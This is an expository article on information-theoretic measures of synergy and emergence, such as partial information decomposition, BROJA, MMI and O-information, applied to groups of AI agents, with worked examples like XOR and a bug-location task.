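# Information-theoretic measures of synergy and emergence in groups of AI agents

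## What it means for a group to carry information its members lack

Information-theoretic measures of synergy estimate, in bits, how much a group reveals about a question that none of its members reveals alone. They grew out of information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon published in 1948 to deal with signals on noisy lines. Neuroscientists have used such measures on recordings of neurons for years, and a few researchers have recently applied them to groups of AI agents, programs that run on a language model, take actions and exchange messages.

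AI researchers often describe a team of agents as more than the sum of its parts. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that researchers cannot compare or properly dispute such claims without a shared formal criterion. Such claims also matter for safety because, under the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, general capability could first appear in a network of agents that are not individually general, and tests of single agents would miss it.

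### Two agents and one question

Suppose two agents, A and B, each receive one random bit, a 0 or a 1 with equal odds, and neither has access to the other's. Someone asks whether the two bits differ. There are four equally likely cases:

| A's bit | B's bit | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | no |

If A holds a 0, the answer is "yes" when B holds a 1 and "no" when B holds a 0, and A has no reason to expect one more than the other. If A holds a 1, the same is true with the cases swapped. Either way, A guesses right half the time, as it would without the bit. B is no better off, but the two bits together determine the answer.

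Engineers call this operation "exclusive or", or XOR. Griffith and Koch (2012), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, treat it as the canonical example of synergistic information. It is an extreme example because, according to *Information Synergy Maximizes the Growth Rate of Heterogeneous Groups* (2023), XOR is the only common logic gate where neither input alone carries any information about the output. The example extends to larger groups if the question is whether the number of 1s is odd. If ten agents each hold one fair bit, any nine of them could pool their bits and still do no better than a coin toss.

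### Counting in bits

To put numbers on "no better off" and "certain", one first needs a measure of uncertainty. Shannon's measure is entropy, written H. For a variable X whose possible values x have probabilities p(x),

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)).

The term log₂(1/p(x)) is the surprise of outcome x. It is large for rare outcomes and zero for certain ones. Entropy is the average surprise, measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. A fair coin has ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 bit of entropy, and a coin with heads on both sides has 0 bits. Two independent fair coins have four outcomes, each with probability ¼ and surprise log₂4 = 2 bits, so their joint entropy is 2 bits.

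Varley (2023), in *Information Theory for Complex Systems Scientists*, suggests reading entropy as the average number of well-chosen yes/no questions needed to determine a variable's value. A fair die takes about 2.59 questions, while a loaded one that lands on 2 two-thirds of the time takes only about 1.7. The figure depends on what the observer already knows, so unlike mass, it is not a fixed property of the die. An agent that gives the same reply whatever happens has zero entropy, so nobody can learn anything from its replies.

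Mutual information, written I, is the number of bits that knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Here H(Y|X), the conditional entropy, is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Mutual information also equals H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, illustrate partial dependence with two linked coins, each fair by itself, that land alike four times in five. Each coin has 1 bit of entropy, but the pair has only about 1.7 bits, so each coin carries about 0.3 bits of information about the other.

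In the XOR case, X₁ is A's bit, X₂ is B's bit and Y is the answer. "Yes" and "no" are equally likely, so H(Y) = 1 bit.

- With A's bit alone, the uncertainty about the answer is still 1 bit, so I(X₁;Y) = 1 − 1 = 0.
- With B's bit alone, likewise, I(X₂;Y) = 1 − 1 = 0.
- With both bits no uncertainty remains, so I(X₁,X₂;Y) = 1 − 0 = 1.

The pair carries one bit of information about the answer Y and neither member alone carries any, so the whole bit is synergy, which is information available only from both members together.

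Mutual information is symmetric, so it has no direction, and it doesn't show what kind of relation two variables have. Timme and Lapish give the example of two neurons that share 0.05 bits. We can't tell from that figure whether one excites or inhibits the other. Similarly, the linked coins would have the same mutual information if they landed *unlike* four times in five. An agent that always copies its neighbour gets the same score as one that always contradicts it.

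### Conditioning on a third variable

Conditional mutual information is the information X gives about Y for someone who already knows a third variable Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z).

In the XOR case, someone who knows only B's bit still has 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer, and learning A's bit removes all of it. So I(X₁;Y|X₂) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit, even though A's bit alone gives no information about the answer (I(X₁;Y) = 0).

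Varley points out that someone who tested every pair of variables (A's bit with B's, A's with the answer, B's with the answer) would get zero each time and conclude that nothing in the system is connected, even though the two bits together determine the answer. Monitoring a network of agents by checking which pairs correlate can miss this kind of dependence.

Conditioning on a third variable can also remove shared information. Timme and Lapish imagine three magic coins that always land the same way. Any two of them share 1 bit, but they share none once the third is known, because the third determines the other two. Two agents that read the same news story can look connected for the same reason without exchanging a message. Pairwise tests therefore overestimate interaction where information is redundant and underestimate it where information is synergistic.

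Conditional mutual information does not measure synergy alone. If the question is instead "what is A's bit?", I(X₁;Y|X₂) is again 1 bit, even though B contributes nothing. The bit counts as synergy in the XOR case only because neither source has any information about Y by itself. Most real groups fall between these two cases, and partial information decomposition handles the mixture by splitting the total information into redundant, unique and synergistic parts.

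### Adding time

The agents described so far answer one question once. Working agents act over many rounds, so we often want to know how well the group's present state predicts its later state. Time-delayed mutual information, I(Xₜ;Xₜ₊ℓ), measures this as the mutual information between a system's state at time t and its state after a lag of ℓ steps.

Suppose we change the XOR case slightly so that both agents post a bit in every round. B always tosses a new coin. A tosses a coin in the first round and after that posts a 1 if the previous round's two bits differed and a 0 if they matched. The next round's pair of bits has 2 bits of entropy. Someone who knows the current pair can work out A's next bit but not B's, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains, and the time-delayed mutual information at a lag of one round is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The current pair therefore partly predicts the next round, although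 neither agent's current bit alone gives any information about it.

The figure drops to zero at a lag of two rounds, because A's bit at that point depends on a coin that B has not tossed yet.

### Parts, target and lag

Anyone computing such a measure must first choose what counts as a part, what the target is (the variable the parts carry information about), and what lag to use. The theory does not determine any of these choices, as Riedl and Rosas acknowledge.

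A part is usually one agent, but it could be a team of agents or something inside a single model, such as a layer or a neuron. The choice of parts can create or remove synergy. If A and B count as a single part, the XOR synergy disappears because that part carries the whole bit by itself. Griffith and Koch add a third source, which already contains the answer, to the two XOR inputs. By their account, the synergy falls to zero because one part now gives the answer by itself. Adding a duplicate of A doesn't change the synergy. In a network of agents, the third source might be a coordinator that has read both messages. The group has no synergy about the answer if the coordinator counts as a part, and one bit if it doesn't, even though the same agents exchange the same messages.

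The target matters just as much. Here are the same two fair bits against four different targets, in bits of mutual information:

| Target | A's bit alone | B's bit alone | Both bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the bits differ (XOR) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Whether both bits are 1 (AND) | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 |
| A's bit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both bits, in order | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the AND row, each bit helps somewhat on its own, because if A holds a 0, "both are 1" is ruled out, while a 1 makes both answers equally likely. The two bits together carry 0.811, more than the 0.622 sum of their separate figures. How much of the 0.811 is synergy depends on how much the two contributions overlap, which mutual information alone can't determine.

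Choosing the wrong lag can completely hide a real dependence, as the two-round example showed. Timme and Lapish warn of the same error in neuroscience, where an analyst might assume a delay of 100 milliseconds between two signals when the true delay is 200. They advise using knowledge of the system to set the delay or, if that isn't possible, scanning a range of delays. However, an analyst who tries enough settings will probably find one that gives the hoped-for result.

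Riedl and Rosas recommend fixing all three choices on theoretical grounds, stating them, and reporting at least one alternative for each. This seems like a minimum requirement, because "this network has 0.4 bits of synergy" can't be interpreted without knowing which parts were measured, what the information is about, and how far ahead it predicts.

### Three meanings of synergy and emergence

Information that exists only in the whole is one of several things people mean by "synergy" or "emergence". Griffith and Koch noted in 2012 that earlier work in information theory had used "synergy" for several distinct concepts, and the range of meanings is wider in AI.

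In work on multi-agent systems, "synergy" usually refers to results: a team scores higher than its best member, or than the same agents working independently. A team can do this without carrying any information its members lack, and it can carry such information without doing well. An example of the first case, shown in the bottom row of the table, is a two-question quiz in which A knows only the first answer and B only the second. Together they get full marks, which neither could manage alone, but each bit of the team's answer comes from a single member. The second case occurs if the two XOR agents pool their bits but a fault makes them always report the opposite of the truth. Their report is wrong every time, but it still carries one full bit that neither agent's own bit carries, because the mathematics does not take into account whether an answer is correct.

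Even when nothing is faulty, an analyst can measure synergy in a group that hasn't combined its information. If the XOR agents never communicate, their two bits still jointly determine the correct answer, so taking that answer as the target gives one bit of synergy. Taking the group's actual report as the target would expose the problem, because a blind guess shares no information with the bits.

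"Emergence" also refers to abilities that appear abruptly as developers train larger models. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) traces this use to a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, who applied the term to abilities that larger models have but smaller ones lack, and that nobody could predict by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a test of three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. A follow-up study found that some of these jumps become smooth improvements under a more continuous measure of success, but other researchers doubt how far that finding generalises.

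That dispute is about how one model compares with smaller models, not how a whole compares with its parts. Krakauer and colleagues object to the label on other grounds. They argue that emergence, as complexity science uses the term, requires a new and shorter description of a system that still predicts its behaviour, and that it need not be abrupt. Fluid dynamics, for example, provides such a description for a vast number of molecules.

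From here on, "synergy" means information that only the whole carries, not a gain in performance or a jump in ability with scale. Under Riedl and Rosas's criterion, a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task. This condition is clear enough to test, but it doesn't measure competence, because a pair of agents can meet it while getting every answer wrong. Only experiments can show whether groups with more synergy also do better work.

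## Partial information decomposition

In the AND example, the two agents jointly carry 0.811 bits and each alone carries 0.311, but mutual information can't show how much of the total is synergy. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) proposed a general scheme, now called partial information decomposition (PID), for splitting up such totals. Researchers have since used PID in neuroscience, machine learning, quantum information and the study of algorithmic fairness, but they still don't agree on how to calculate the pieces.

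### Three equations and four unknowns

For two sources X₁ and X₂ (here, two agents) and a target Y, PID splits the total information into four pieces. Redundancy (Red) is information about Y that each source carries by itself. Unique information (Un₁ and Un₂) is information that one source carries and the other doesn't. Synergy (Syn) is available only from both together. The pieces have to add up to quantities that Shannon's theory already supplies:

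I(X₁,X₂;Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

I(X₁;Y) = Red + Un₁

I(X₂;Y) = Red + Un₂

With three equations and four unknowns, there are infinitely many solutions. If the redundancy in the AND case (are both bits 1?) is r, each agent's unique information is 0.311 − r, and the synergy is 0.811 − 0.311 − 0.311 + r, or 0.189 + r. If no piece may be negative, r can be anything from 0 to 0.311, so the synergy can be anything from 0.189 to 0.5. More data wouldn't help, because we already know every probability exactly. A unique solution requires another definition, usually a redundancy function, which is a formula for Red. The other three quantities can then be calculated from the equations.

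Shannon's quantities do settle the difference between synergy and redundancy:

Syn − Red = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y).

This is the interaction information, which neuroscientists have long used as a synergy score. Williams and Beer object that it combines synergy and redundancy in one number, so the two can cancel. One of their examples has half a bit of each, and its interaction information is zero. With three sources, pure synergy and pure redundancy can even get the same score. The score is +1 when the target is the parity of three fair bits (whether the number of 1s is odd), which is pure synergy, and also when the three sources are all copies of the target, which is pure redundancy.

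### Four definitions

Williams and Beer's own redundancy function, I_min, starts from single outcomes. The specific information that a source Xᵢ carries about the outcome y is the average drop in the surprise of y once Xᵢ is known:

I(Y=y;Xᵢ) = Σₓ p(x|y) [log₂(1/p(y)) − log₂(1/p(y|x))].

For each outcome, I_min takes the smallest specific information that any source carries, and then averages over outcomes:

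I_min = Σ_y p(y) minᵢ I(Y=y;Xᵢ).

Going outcome by outcome matters because two sources may carry equal amounts of information on average but about different outcomes. Suppose a program has a bug in module 1, a bug in module 2, or no bug, with equal probability. Agent A tests only module 1 and agent B tests only module 2. Together, their results always identify the correct case and provide log₂3 = 1.585 bits of information, while each result alone provides 0.918 bits.

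If there is no bug, either agent's clean test cuts three possibilities to two, a gain of 0.585 bits. If the bug is in module 1, A's test identifies it and gains 1.585 bits, while B's clean test still gains 0.585. A bug in module 2 gives the same values with the agents swapped. The smaller gain is 0.585 bits in all three cases, so I_min gives 0.585 bits of redundancy. That leaves 0.333 bits of unique information for each agent and 0.333 bits of synergy. Williams and Beer, who work through this distribution in abstract form, attribute the synergy to the outcome "no bug", which only the two agents together can confirm or rule out.

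Minimum mutual information, or MMI, is simpler. It averages first and takes the minimum afterwards:

Red = min{I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y)}.

MMI treats everything the less informative source carries as redundant, so that source never has any unique information. In the bug example, MMI gives 0.918 bits of redundancy, no unique information and 0.667 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas call it the canonical choice for Gaussian (bell-curve) variables but warn that it may not suit other data, where it is still an upper bound on redundancy. It is also an upper bound on synergy, because the equations make synergy equal to redundancy plus a constant. A researcher who uses MMI to show that a group is synergistic is therefore using the measure that gives the highest synergy the three equations allow, as long as no piece is negative.

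Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, began with unique information instead. Their measure is called BROJA, after their initials. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) traces the idea behind it to game theory. If a person who sees X₁ has unique information, they must be able to prove it by doing better than a person who sees X₂ in some decision with some set of rewards.

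How well someone does with X₁ alone depends only on how X₁ relates to the target, and likewise for X₂. It makes no difference how the two sources relate to each other. Bertschinger and colleagues conclude that unique information should depend only on those two source–target relationships. They consider every joint distribution Q that leaves both relationships unchanged, and take the smallest conditional mutual information among them:

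Un₁ = min over Q of I_Q(X₁;Y|X₂).

Roughly, this rearranges how the sources occur together to minimize synergy, then counts whatever information X₁ still adds to X₂ as unique. In the bug example, the location of the bug determines both test results, so the only permitted Q is the real distribution. Each agent then has 1.585 − 0.918 = 0.667 bits of unique information, the redundancy is 0.252 bits, and the synergy is zero.

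Bertschinger and colleagues also prove that BROJA gives the least synergy of any non-negative measure whose redundancy and unique information depend only on the source–target relationships. I_min and MMI are both such measures. Of the three, BROJA gives the least synergy, MMI gives the most, and I_min is somewhere between them. In the bug example, BROJA gives 0 bits, I_min gives 0.333 and MMI gives 0.667.

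Synergistic disclosure defines synergy directly. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *An operational information decomposition via synergistic disclosure*, took the idea from research on data privacy. Imagine someone who sees all the sources and may publish a message V, on condition that V reveals nothing about any single source. The synergy is the most that such a message can reveal about the target:

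Syn = max over V of I(V;Y), where V is independent of X₁ and independent of X₂.

Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the best message. For two independent fair bits, the best message is always their XOR. In the bug example, any message that shifted the odds between the three cases would also reveal something about at least one agent's test, so no useful message exists and the synergy is zero.

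### The gates in bits

The table below gives the synergy in bits under each definition. The last row is the two-bit copy, a much-debated case in which the target consists of both sources together.

| Target | Total information | I_min | MMI | BROJA | Synergistic disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two fair bits differ (XOR) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Whether both are 1 (AND) | 0.811 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.311 |
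| Where the bug is | 1.585 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |
| Both fair bits, in order (two-bit copy) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

XOR leaves no room for disagreement between these four, because neither bit alone carries anything that could be redundant or unique.

For AND, MMI gives a redundancy of 0.311, so neither bit has unique information and the synergy is 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5. I_min gives the same values because the two bits are equally informative about each outcome. BROJA also gives these values, because the two bits relate to the target in exactly the same way. Seeing one is therefore never more useful for a decision than seeing the other, which means neither has unique information.

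For synergistic disclosure, the message is whether the two bits differ. If they differ, the AND is 0. If they match, both are 0 or both are 1 with equal probability, so 1 bit of uncertainty about the AND remains. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so the message carries 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits of information about the AND.

That leaves 0.5 bits that someone can't publish without revealing something about the individual bits. Rosas and colleagues loosely associate this remainder with redundancy, but it can't be redundancy in Williams and Beer's sense, because neither source carries more than 0.311 bits. The disclosure pieces add up to the total, but they don't satisfy the other two equations. So 0.311 and 0.5 measure slightly different quantities. The first is the amount someone can release while keeping each source private, and the second is what remains after subtracting everything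 the sources carry individually.

The two-bit copy is a harder case. The total is 2 bits and each source carries 1. MMI counts 1 bit as redundancy because both sources carry that amount, which forces the synergy to be 2 − 1 = 1 bit. Yet one source carries the first half of the target and the other the second, so it's hard to see what information they share. I_min has the same flaw, because each bit halves the possibilities for every outcome and the formula compares only amounts. BROJA gives the answer most people would expect. The target determines both sources, so the real distribution is again the only permitted Q. Each source therefore has 1 bit of unique information, and redundancy and synergy are both zero.

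Synergistic disclosure also gives 1 bit of synergy here. Rosas and colleagues defend the result because revealing the XOR of the two bits gives information about the target without revealing either bit. They interpret the 1 bit as a capacity, the most synergy that these two sources could carry about *any* target. By the same calculation, ten independent fair coins have a capacity of 9 bits. This capacity is reasonable to measure, but it isn't evidence that the sources cooperate. Two agents that never interact can produce the same pattern when the target is their joint next move.

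Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*, show how widely measures of synergy and redundancy can disagree. In their example, two source bits are never both 1, and the target is 1 if either of them is. Together the sources carry 1 bit of information about the target, and each alone carries 0.311 bits. The nine measures they compared gave synergy values from 0.292 to 0.689 bits and redundancy values from slightly below zero to 0.311 bits. Four of the nine, including I_min, MMI and BROJA, gave no unique information. Lyu and colleagues find that implausible, because a 1 from either source determines the target, while the 0 from the other source does not.

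### Three or more sources

With a third agent, some information fits none of the four categories, such as a bit that C carries alone and that A and B can also work out together. Williams and Beer's general construction handles such cases in four steps.

1. List every group of agents that could pool what it has. For three agents there are seven: A, B, C, AB, AC, BC and ABC.
2. Form collections of these groups, and for each collection consider the information that every group in it carries. Drop any group that contains another group in the same collection, because whatever A carries, AB carries too. For three agents, 18 collections remain.
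3. Put the collections in order. One collection is below another if every group in the higher one contains some group in the lower one. For example, {A}{B} is below {A}, since anything that A and B each carry is among the things A carries. The ordered structure is the redundancy lattice.
4. Calculate the redundancy of each collection, then work upwards from the bottom. Each piece is the redundancy of its collection minus all the pieces below it. This subtraction is Möbius inversion:

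piece(α) = Red(α) − Σ piece(β), summed over every β below α.

For two agents, this reproduces the original four pieces. The bottom of the lattice, {A}{B}, is the redundancy. Subtracting it from A's mutual information with the target gives A's unique information, and likewise for B. Subtracting all three from the total leaves the synergy. For three agents, the pieces are as follows.

| Who carries the information | Collections | Number |
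|---|---|---|
| Each of the three agents | {A}{B}{C} | 1 |
| Each of two agents, but not the third | {A}{B}, {A}{C}, {B}{C} | 3 |
| One agent, and also the other two together | {A}{BC}, {B}{AC}, {C}{AB} | 3 |
| One agent only | {A}, {B}, {C} | 3 |
| Every pair, but no single agent | {AB}{AC}{BC} | 1 |
| Two of the three pairs | {AB}{AC}, {AB}{BC}, {AC}{BC} | 3 |
| One pair only | {AB}, {AC}, {BC} | 3 |
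| Only all three together | {ABC} | 1 |

As a test, suppose agents A and B hold the fair bits of an XOR, a coordinator C has read both messages and holds the answer, and redundancy is measured with I_min. Neither A nor B alone carries any information about the answer, so every collection that includes either one on its own has zero redundancy. The first non-zero value in the lattice is at {C}{AB}. C and the pair AB carry the same 1 bit, so their redundancy is 1 bit, and because everything below is zero, the piece is also 1 bit. {C} has 1 bit of mutual information, but subtracting the piece below it leaves zero, so C has no unique information. Every other piece higher up is zero for the same reason. Adding the coordinator removes the synergy in the strict sense, as it did when the parts were first chosen, but the lattice shows that the bit is now redundant between C and the pair AB.

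A drawback of the decomposition is that the number of pieces grows rapidly with the number of sources. Two sources give 4 pieces, three give 18 (also the count in *Multivariate information measures*, 2011), four give 166 and five give 7,579. These totals are the Dedekind numbers, a sequence from combinatorics, minus two. Williams and Beer note that eight sources already produce more than 5 × 10²² pieces. Shannon's theory supplies only 3, 7 and 15 equations for two, three and four sources, so the redundancy function has to supply a growing share of the constraints. Riedl and Rosas put the practical limit below six sources.

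Nobody computes the full decomposition for a group of ten agents. A feasible alternative is to run the two-source version on every pair of agents, or the three-source version on every triple, and combine the results. However, the pairwise version misses any dependence that appears only when three agents are considered together.

Rosas and colleagues propose another approach, called the backbone. It measures how much information about the target can be disclosed without revealing anything about any single source, then any pair, then any triple, and so on. The drops from one level to the next give only as many pieces as there are sources, and none can be negative. If the target is the parity of ten fair bits, the whole bit appears in the tenth piece. The backbone shows how many agents have to combine, but not which ones.

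### Properties that cannot hold together

Since the equations leave a gap, researchers have tried to fill it by listing properties that any sensible measure should have, in the hope that only one measure would have them all. It turned out that no measure can. The main properties are these:

- Non-negativity, also known as local positivity: no piece is below zero.
- Re-encoding invariance: relabelling the values of a source or the target changes nothing. Uncertainty about tomorrow's temperature shouldn't depend on whether the forecast is in Celsius or Fahrenheit.
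- The target chain rule: if the target has two components, the redundancy about both equals the redundancy about the first plus the redundancy about the second once the first is known. Mutual information obeys the same rule.
- The identity property: if the target is simply the two sources side by side, their redundancy equals the mutual information between them.
- Independent identity, a weaker version: if those two sources are independent, their redundancy is zero. The two-bit copy tests exactly this, and I_min and MMI fail.

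Williams and Beer also proposed three axioms for redundancy: it doesn't depend on the order of the sources, a single source's redundancy equals its mutual information with the target, and adding another source can't increase redundancy.

*Reconsidering unique information* (Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) proved that no measure can satisfy these axioms, non-negativity and the identity property together when there are three or more sources. In its counterexample, agents A and B hold independent fair bits, C holds their XOR, and the target is all three bits. Any two of the bits determine the third, so the target has only 2 bits of entropy, but each agent carries 1 bit about it. If the agents shared no information about the target and no piece were negative, their contributions would total at least 3 bits. So if no piece is negative, at least two of the agents must share some information.

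But A's and B's bits are independent, and the target is a relabelling of those two bits, because they determine C's bit. The identity property therefore makes A and B's redundancy zero. The same argument applies to the other two pairs, so no two agents share any information about the target, which is a contradiction. In Rauh and colleagues' calculation, the piece that every pair carries but no single agent does comes out negative. Each pair carries the full 2 bits, and subtracting the three 1-bit pieces that one agent carries and the other two can together work out leaves at most −1 bit.

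Dropping the identity property, which people invented specifically to fix the two-bit copy, doesn't avoid inconsistency. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) proved in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* that non-negativity, re-encoding invariance and the target chain rule can't all hold when there are two or more sources. Ordinary mutual information has all three properties, so the conflict doesn't come from an assumption peculiar to PID.

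The proof applies the chain rule to the same target in two orders. A and B hold independent fair bits, and the target consists of A's bit and the XOR of both bits. If A's bit comes first, it contributes no redundancy because B has no information about it. Once A's bit is known, A has no further information about the XOR, so the total redundancy is zero. If the XOR comes first, it contributes no redundancy because neither agent alone has any information about it. But once the XOR is known, each agent's bit determines A's bit, so the agents share 1 bit and the total is 1. The target is the same in either order, so re-encoding invariance requires the two totals to match.

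Allowing negative pieces isn't enough to avoid the contradiction. Matthias and colleagues show that it still follows when non-negativity is replaced with two much weaker conditions: a source that carries no information about the target shares none with other sources, and two sources that each determine the target share all the information about it.

Some measures give up the first of these demands. The shared-exclusions measure, for example, gives XOR a redundancy of −0.585 bits. Suppose both agents hold a 0, so the bits match. The agents then share only the knowledge that at least one bit is 0. That leaves three equally likely cases, only one of which has matching bits, so their shared knowledge lowers the probability of the true answer from a half to a third. On this reading, negative redundancy is shared misinformation. The idea is coherent but has odd consequences, such as lowering the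 synergy of XOR from 1 bit to 0.415 through the three equations.

Lyu and colleagues challenge the equations themselves by comparing two systems of three agents. The first is Rauh and colleagues' counterexample, in which the agents together carry 2 bits about the target. In the second, each agent holds three bits, one from each of three separate XOR triples, and the target consists of A's bit from the first triple, B's from the second and C's from the third. These three bits are independent, so the agents together carry 3 bits about the target. In both systems, each agent carries 1 bit about the target, no two agents share any of that information, and any two agents can together work out what the third carries about the target.

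Lyu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the two systems have identical pieces, so neither a sum nor any other formula could recover the total from the pieces. They assume Williams and Beer's three axioms, independent identity, and consistency between the pieces for a smaller group and those for a larger group that contains it.

This result does not apply to I_min and MMI, because they violate independent identity. In any scheme whose pieces add up to the total, the two systems must differ in at least one piece because their totals differ. Rauh and colleagues' −1 is the kind of piece that could account for the difference. Lyu and colleagues prefer to drop the requirement that the pieces add up, and to define synergy and unique information for larger groups without the lattice. Matthias and colleagues reply that this no longer decomposes mutual information. If Red and Un₁ don't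 add up to the information X₁ carries, at least one of them is mislabeled.

The table shows what several measures give up, according to Matthias and colleagues. All four satisfy re-encoding invariance.

| Measure | No negative pieces | Target chain rule | Independent identity | Works for three or more sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I_min | yes | no | no | yes |
| BROJA | yes | no | yes | no |
| Shared exclusions | no | yes | no | yes |
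| Common change in surprisal | no | no | yes | yes |

### Choosing a measure anyway

*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) checks the major measures against every known property and describes the field as a "multiverse" of formalisms. Defenders of PID accept this. Riedl and Rosas argue that if the desirable properties conflict, no measure can be best for every purpose, and that researchers should choose one to suit their problem and kind of data. Matthias and colleagues compare the situation to elections, which people still hold even though Arrow's theorem shows that no ranked voting system meets a short list of reasonable conditions. They also point to artificial neurons that learn successfully by maximising PID quantities, which suggests that the quantities can be useful even while their interpretation is disputed.

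Riedl and Rosas add that many of the measures agree in practice. They cite a comparison by Rosas and colleagues, who calculated the synergy of randomly drawn probability distributions under six measures. Four of them (BROJA, I_min, common change in surprisal, and a measure based on dependency constraints) correlated with one another above 0.94. Synergistic disclosure correlated with the others at only about 0.70 and tended to give lower values. A measure that works on individual outcomes correlated at about 0.50 and tended to give higher values.

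The high correlation is only partly reassuring. It means that the measures rank distributions in much the same way, but they can still differ on whether a particular system has any synergy. Random distributions also rarely resemble the bug example or the two-bit copy, where the same measures give different results, and agents with assigned roles may not behave like random distributions. The six measures didn't include MMI, which Riedl and Rosas describe as a common choice.

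Decomposition is less problematic with two sources than with three. For two sources, BROJA satisfies non-negativity, re-encoding invariance and the full identity property, and gives up only the chain rule. Lyu and colleagues offer a two-source formula that needs no optimisation and meets every requirement they list, but they don't require synergy to be non-negative. If two agents always send the same signal as each other, and that signal matches a fair-bit target 80% of the time, the formula strangely assigns 0.18 bits of unique information to each agent and −0.18 bits of synergy to the pair.

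Synergy can also be bounded without choosing a measure. For any two-source measure that satisfies the three equations and has no negative terms, synergy is at least I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y), or zero if that is negative. It is at most I(X₁,X₂;Y) minus the larger of I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y). For XOR, both limits are 1 bit. For AND they are 0.189 and 0.5 bits, and for the two-bit copy they are 0 and 1 bit. If one also accepts Bertschinger and colleagues' principle that unique information depends only on how each source relates to the target, BROJA gives a tighter lower limit. AND then has exactly 0.5 bits of synergy, while the limits for the two-bit copy remain 0 and 1 bit.

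Someone studying a pair of agents can therefore report both BROJA and MMI synergy. If the BROJA value is above zero, the pair's synergy is positive under every measure in that family. If only the MMI value is above zero, the synergy may come entirely from the choice of formula.

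## Single-number summaries for larger groups

Nobody can compute the full decomposition for ten agents, but several simpler quantities require only Shannon entropies. They use no redundancy function, so two analysts who start from the same probabilities always get the same value. But each quantity combines a huge number of pieces into one number, so very different groups can get the same score.

### Two ways to measure dependence

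Total correlation (TC) compares the agents' separate entropies with the entropy of the whole group:

TC = Σ H(Xᵢ) − H(X₁,…,Xₙ).

It is the number of bits by which someone who treated the agents as independent would overestimate the group's uncertainty.

Dual total correlation (DTC) starts from the group's entropy and removes whatever is private to a single agent:

DTC = H(X₁,…,Xₙ) − Σ H(Xᵢ|X₋ᵢ).

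Here X₋ᵢ means every agent except i, so H(Xᵢ|X₋ᵢ) is the uncertainty about agent i that remains once all the others are known. The randomness left after the subtraction is shared by at least two agents.

Both quantities are zero for independent agents, and for two agents both equal the mutual information. With three or more agents they can differ, and Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, turned the difference into a measure of its own, the O-information (the O is for "organisational"). The sum of the two is the S-information:

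Ω = TC − DTC

S = TC + DTC = Σ I(Xᵢ;X₋ᵢ).

Ω is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy dominates. This is because a group of copies has many constraints keeping its members aligned but little shared randomness, while an XOR-like group has only one constraint and a lot of shared randomness. S measures the overall strength of the dependence, whether redundant or synergistic.

None of these formulas includes a target variable, so an analyst can score a group on its members' actions alone and avoid the awkward choice of a target. However, the score may have nothing to do with the task.

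### Two groups of three

Suppose three agents all post the same random bit. Their separate entropies total 3 bits and the group's entropy is 1 bit, so TC = 3 − 1 = 2. Any two posts reveal the third, so no agent has private information and DTC = 1 − 0 = 1. The O-information is 2 − 1 = +1.

Now suppose A and B post independent random bits and C posts their XOR. Each post on its own is still a fair bit, so the separate entropies again total 3 bits. The group has four equally likely states, so its joint entropy is 2 bits and TC = 3 − 2 = 1. Any two posts determine the third, so DTC = 2 − 0 = 2, and the O-information is 1 − 2 = −1. Counting C as a part destroyed the synergy when the target was the answer, but it doesn't here because O-information describes how the three posts relate to one another.

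For n agents with one bit each, copies score n − 2 and an n-bit XOR scores 2 − n. Rosas and colleagues prove that these are the extremes, so ten such agents can score anywhere from −8 to +8. They also prove that the scores of independent subgroups add up, which causes trouble when we treat the two groups of three as one system of six:

| Group | TC | DTC | Ω | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one bit | 2 | 1 | +1 | 3 |
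| Two bits and their XOR | 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Both groups together | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Three separate pairs, each sharing one bit | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Six unrelated bits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The combined system has the same O-information (Ω) as six independent agents, but its S-information is 6 bits, while theirs is 0. Ω measures only the balance between redundancy and synergy, so it needs to be reported with a measure of how strong the dependencies are. *Heterophily as a generative mechanism for self-organized synergistic interdependencies* (2026) also notes that an Ω near zero can mean either weak dependencies or strong ones that cancel.

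Ω and S together can't always tell two systems apart. Three separate pairs of agents also have Ω = 0 and S = 6, although nothing in that system involves more than two agents. Calculating Ω for each of the 20 possible triples distinguishes it from the combined system. In the combined system, one triple scores +1, one scores −1 and the other 18 score zero, while in the system of pairs all 20 score zero. The average is zero for both systems, so the difference shows in the highest and lowest scores.

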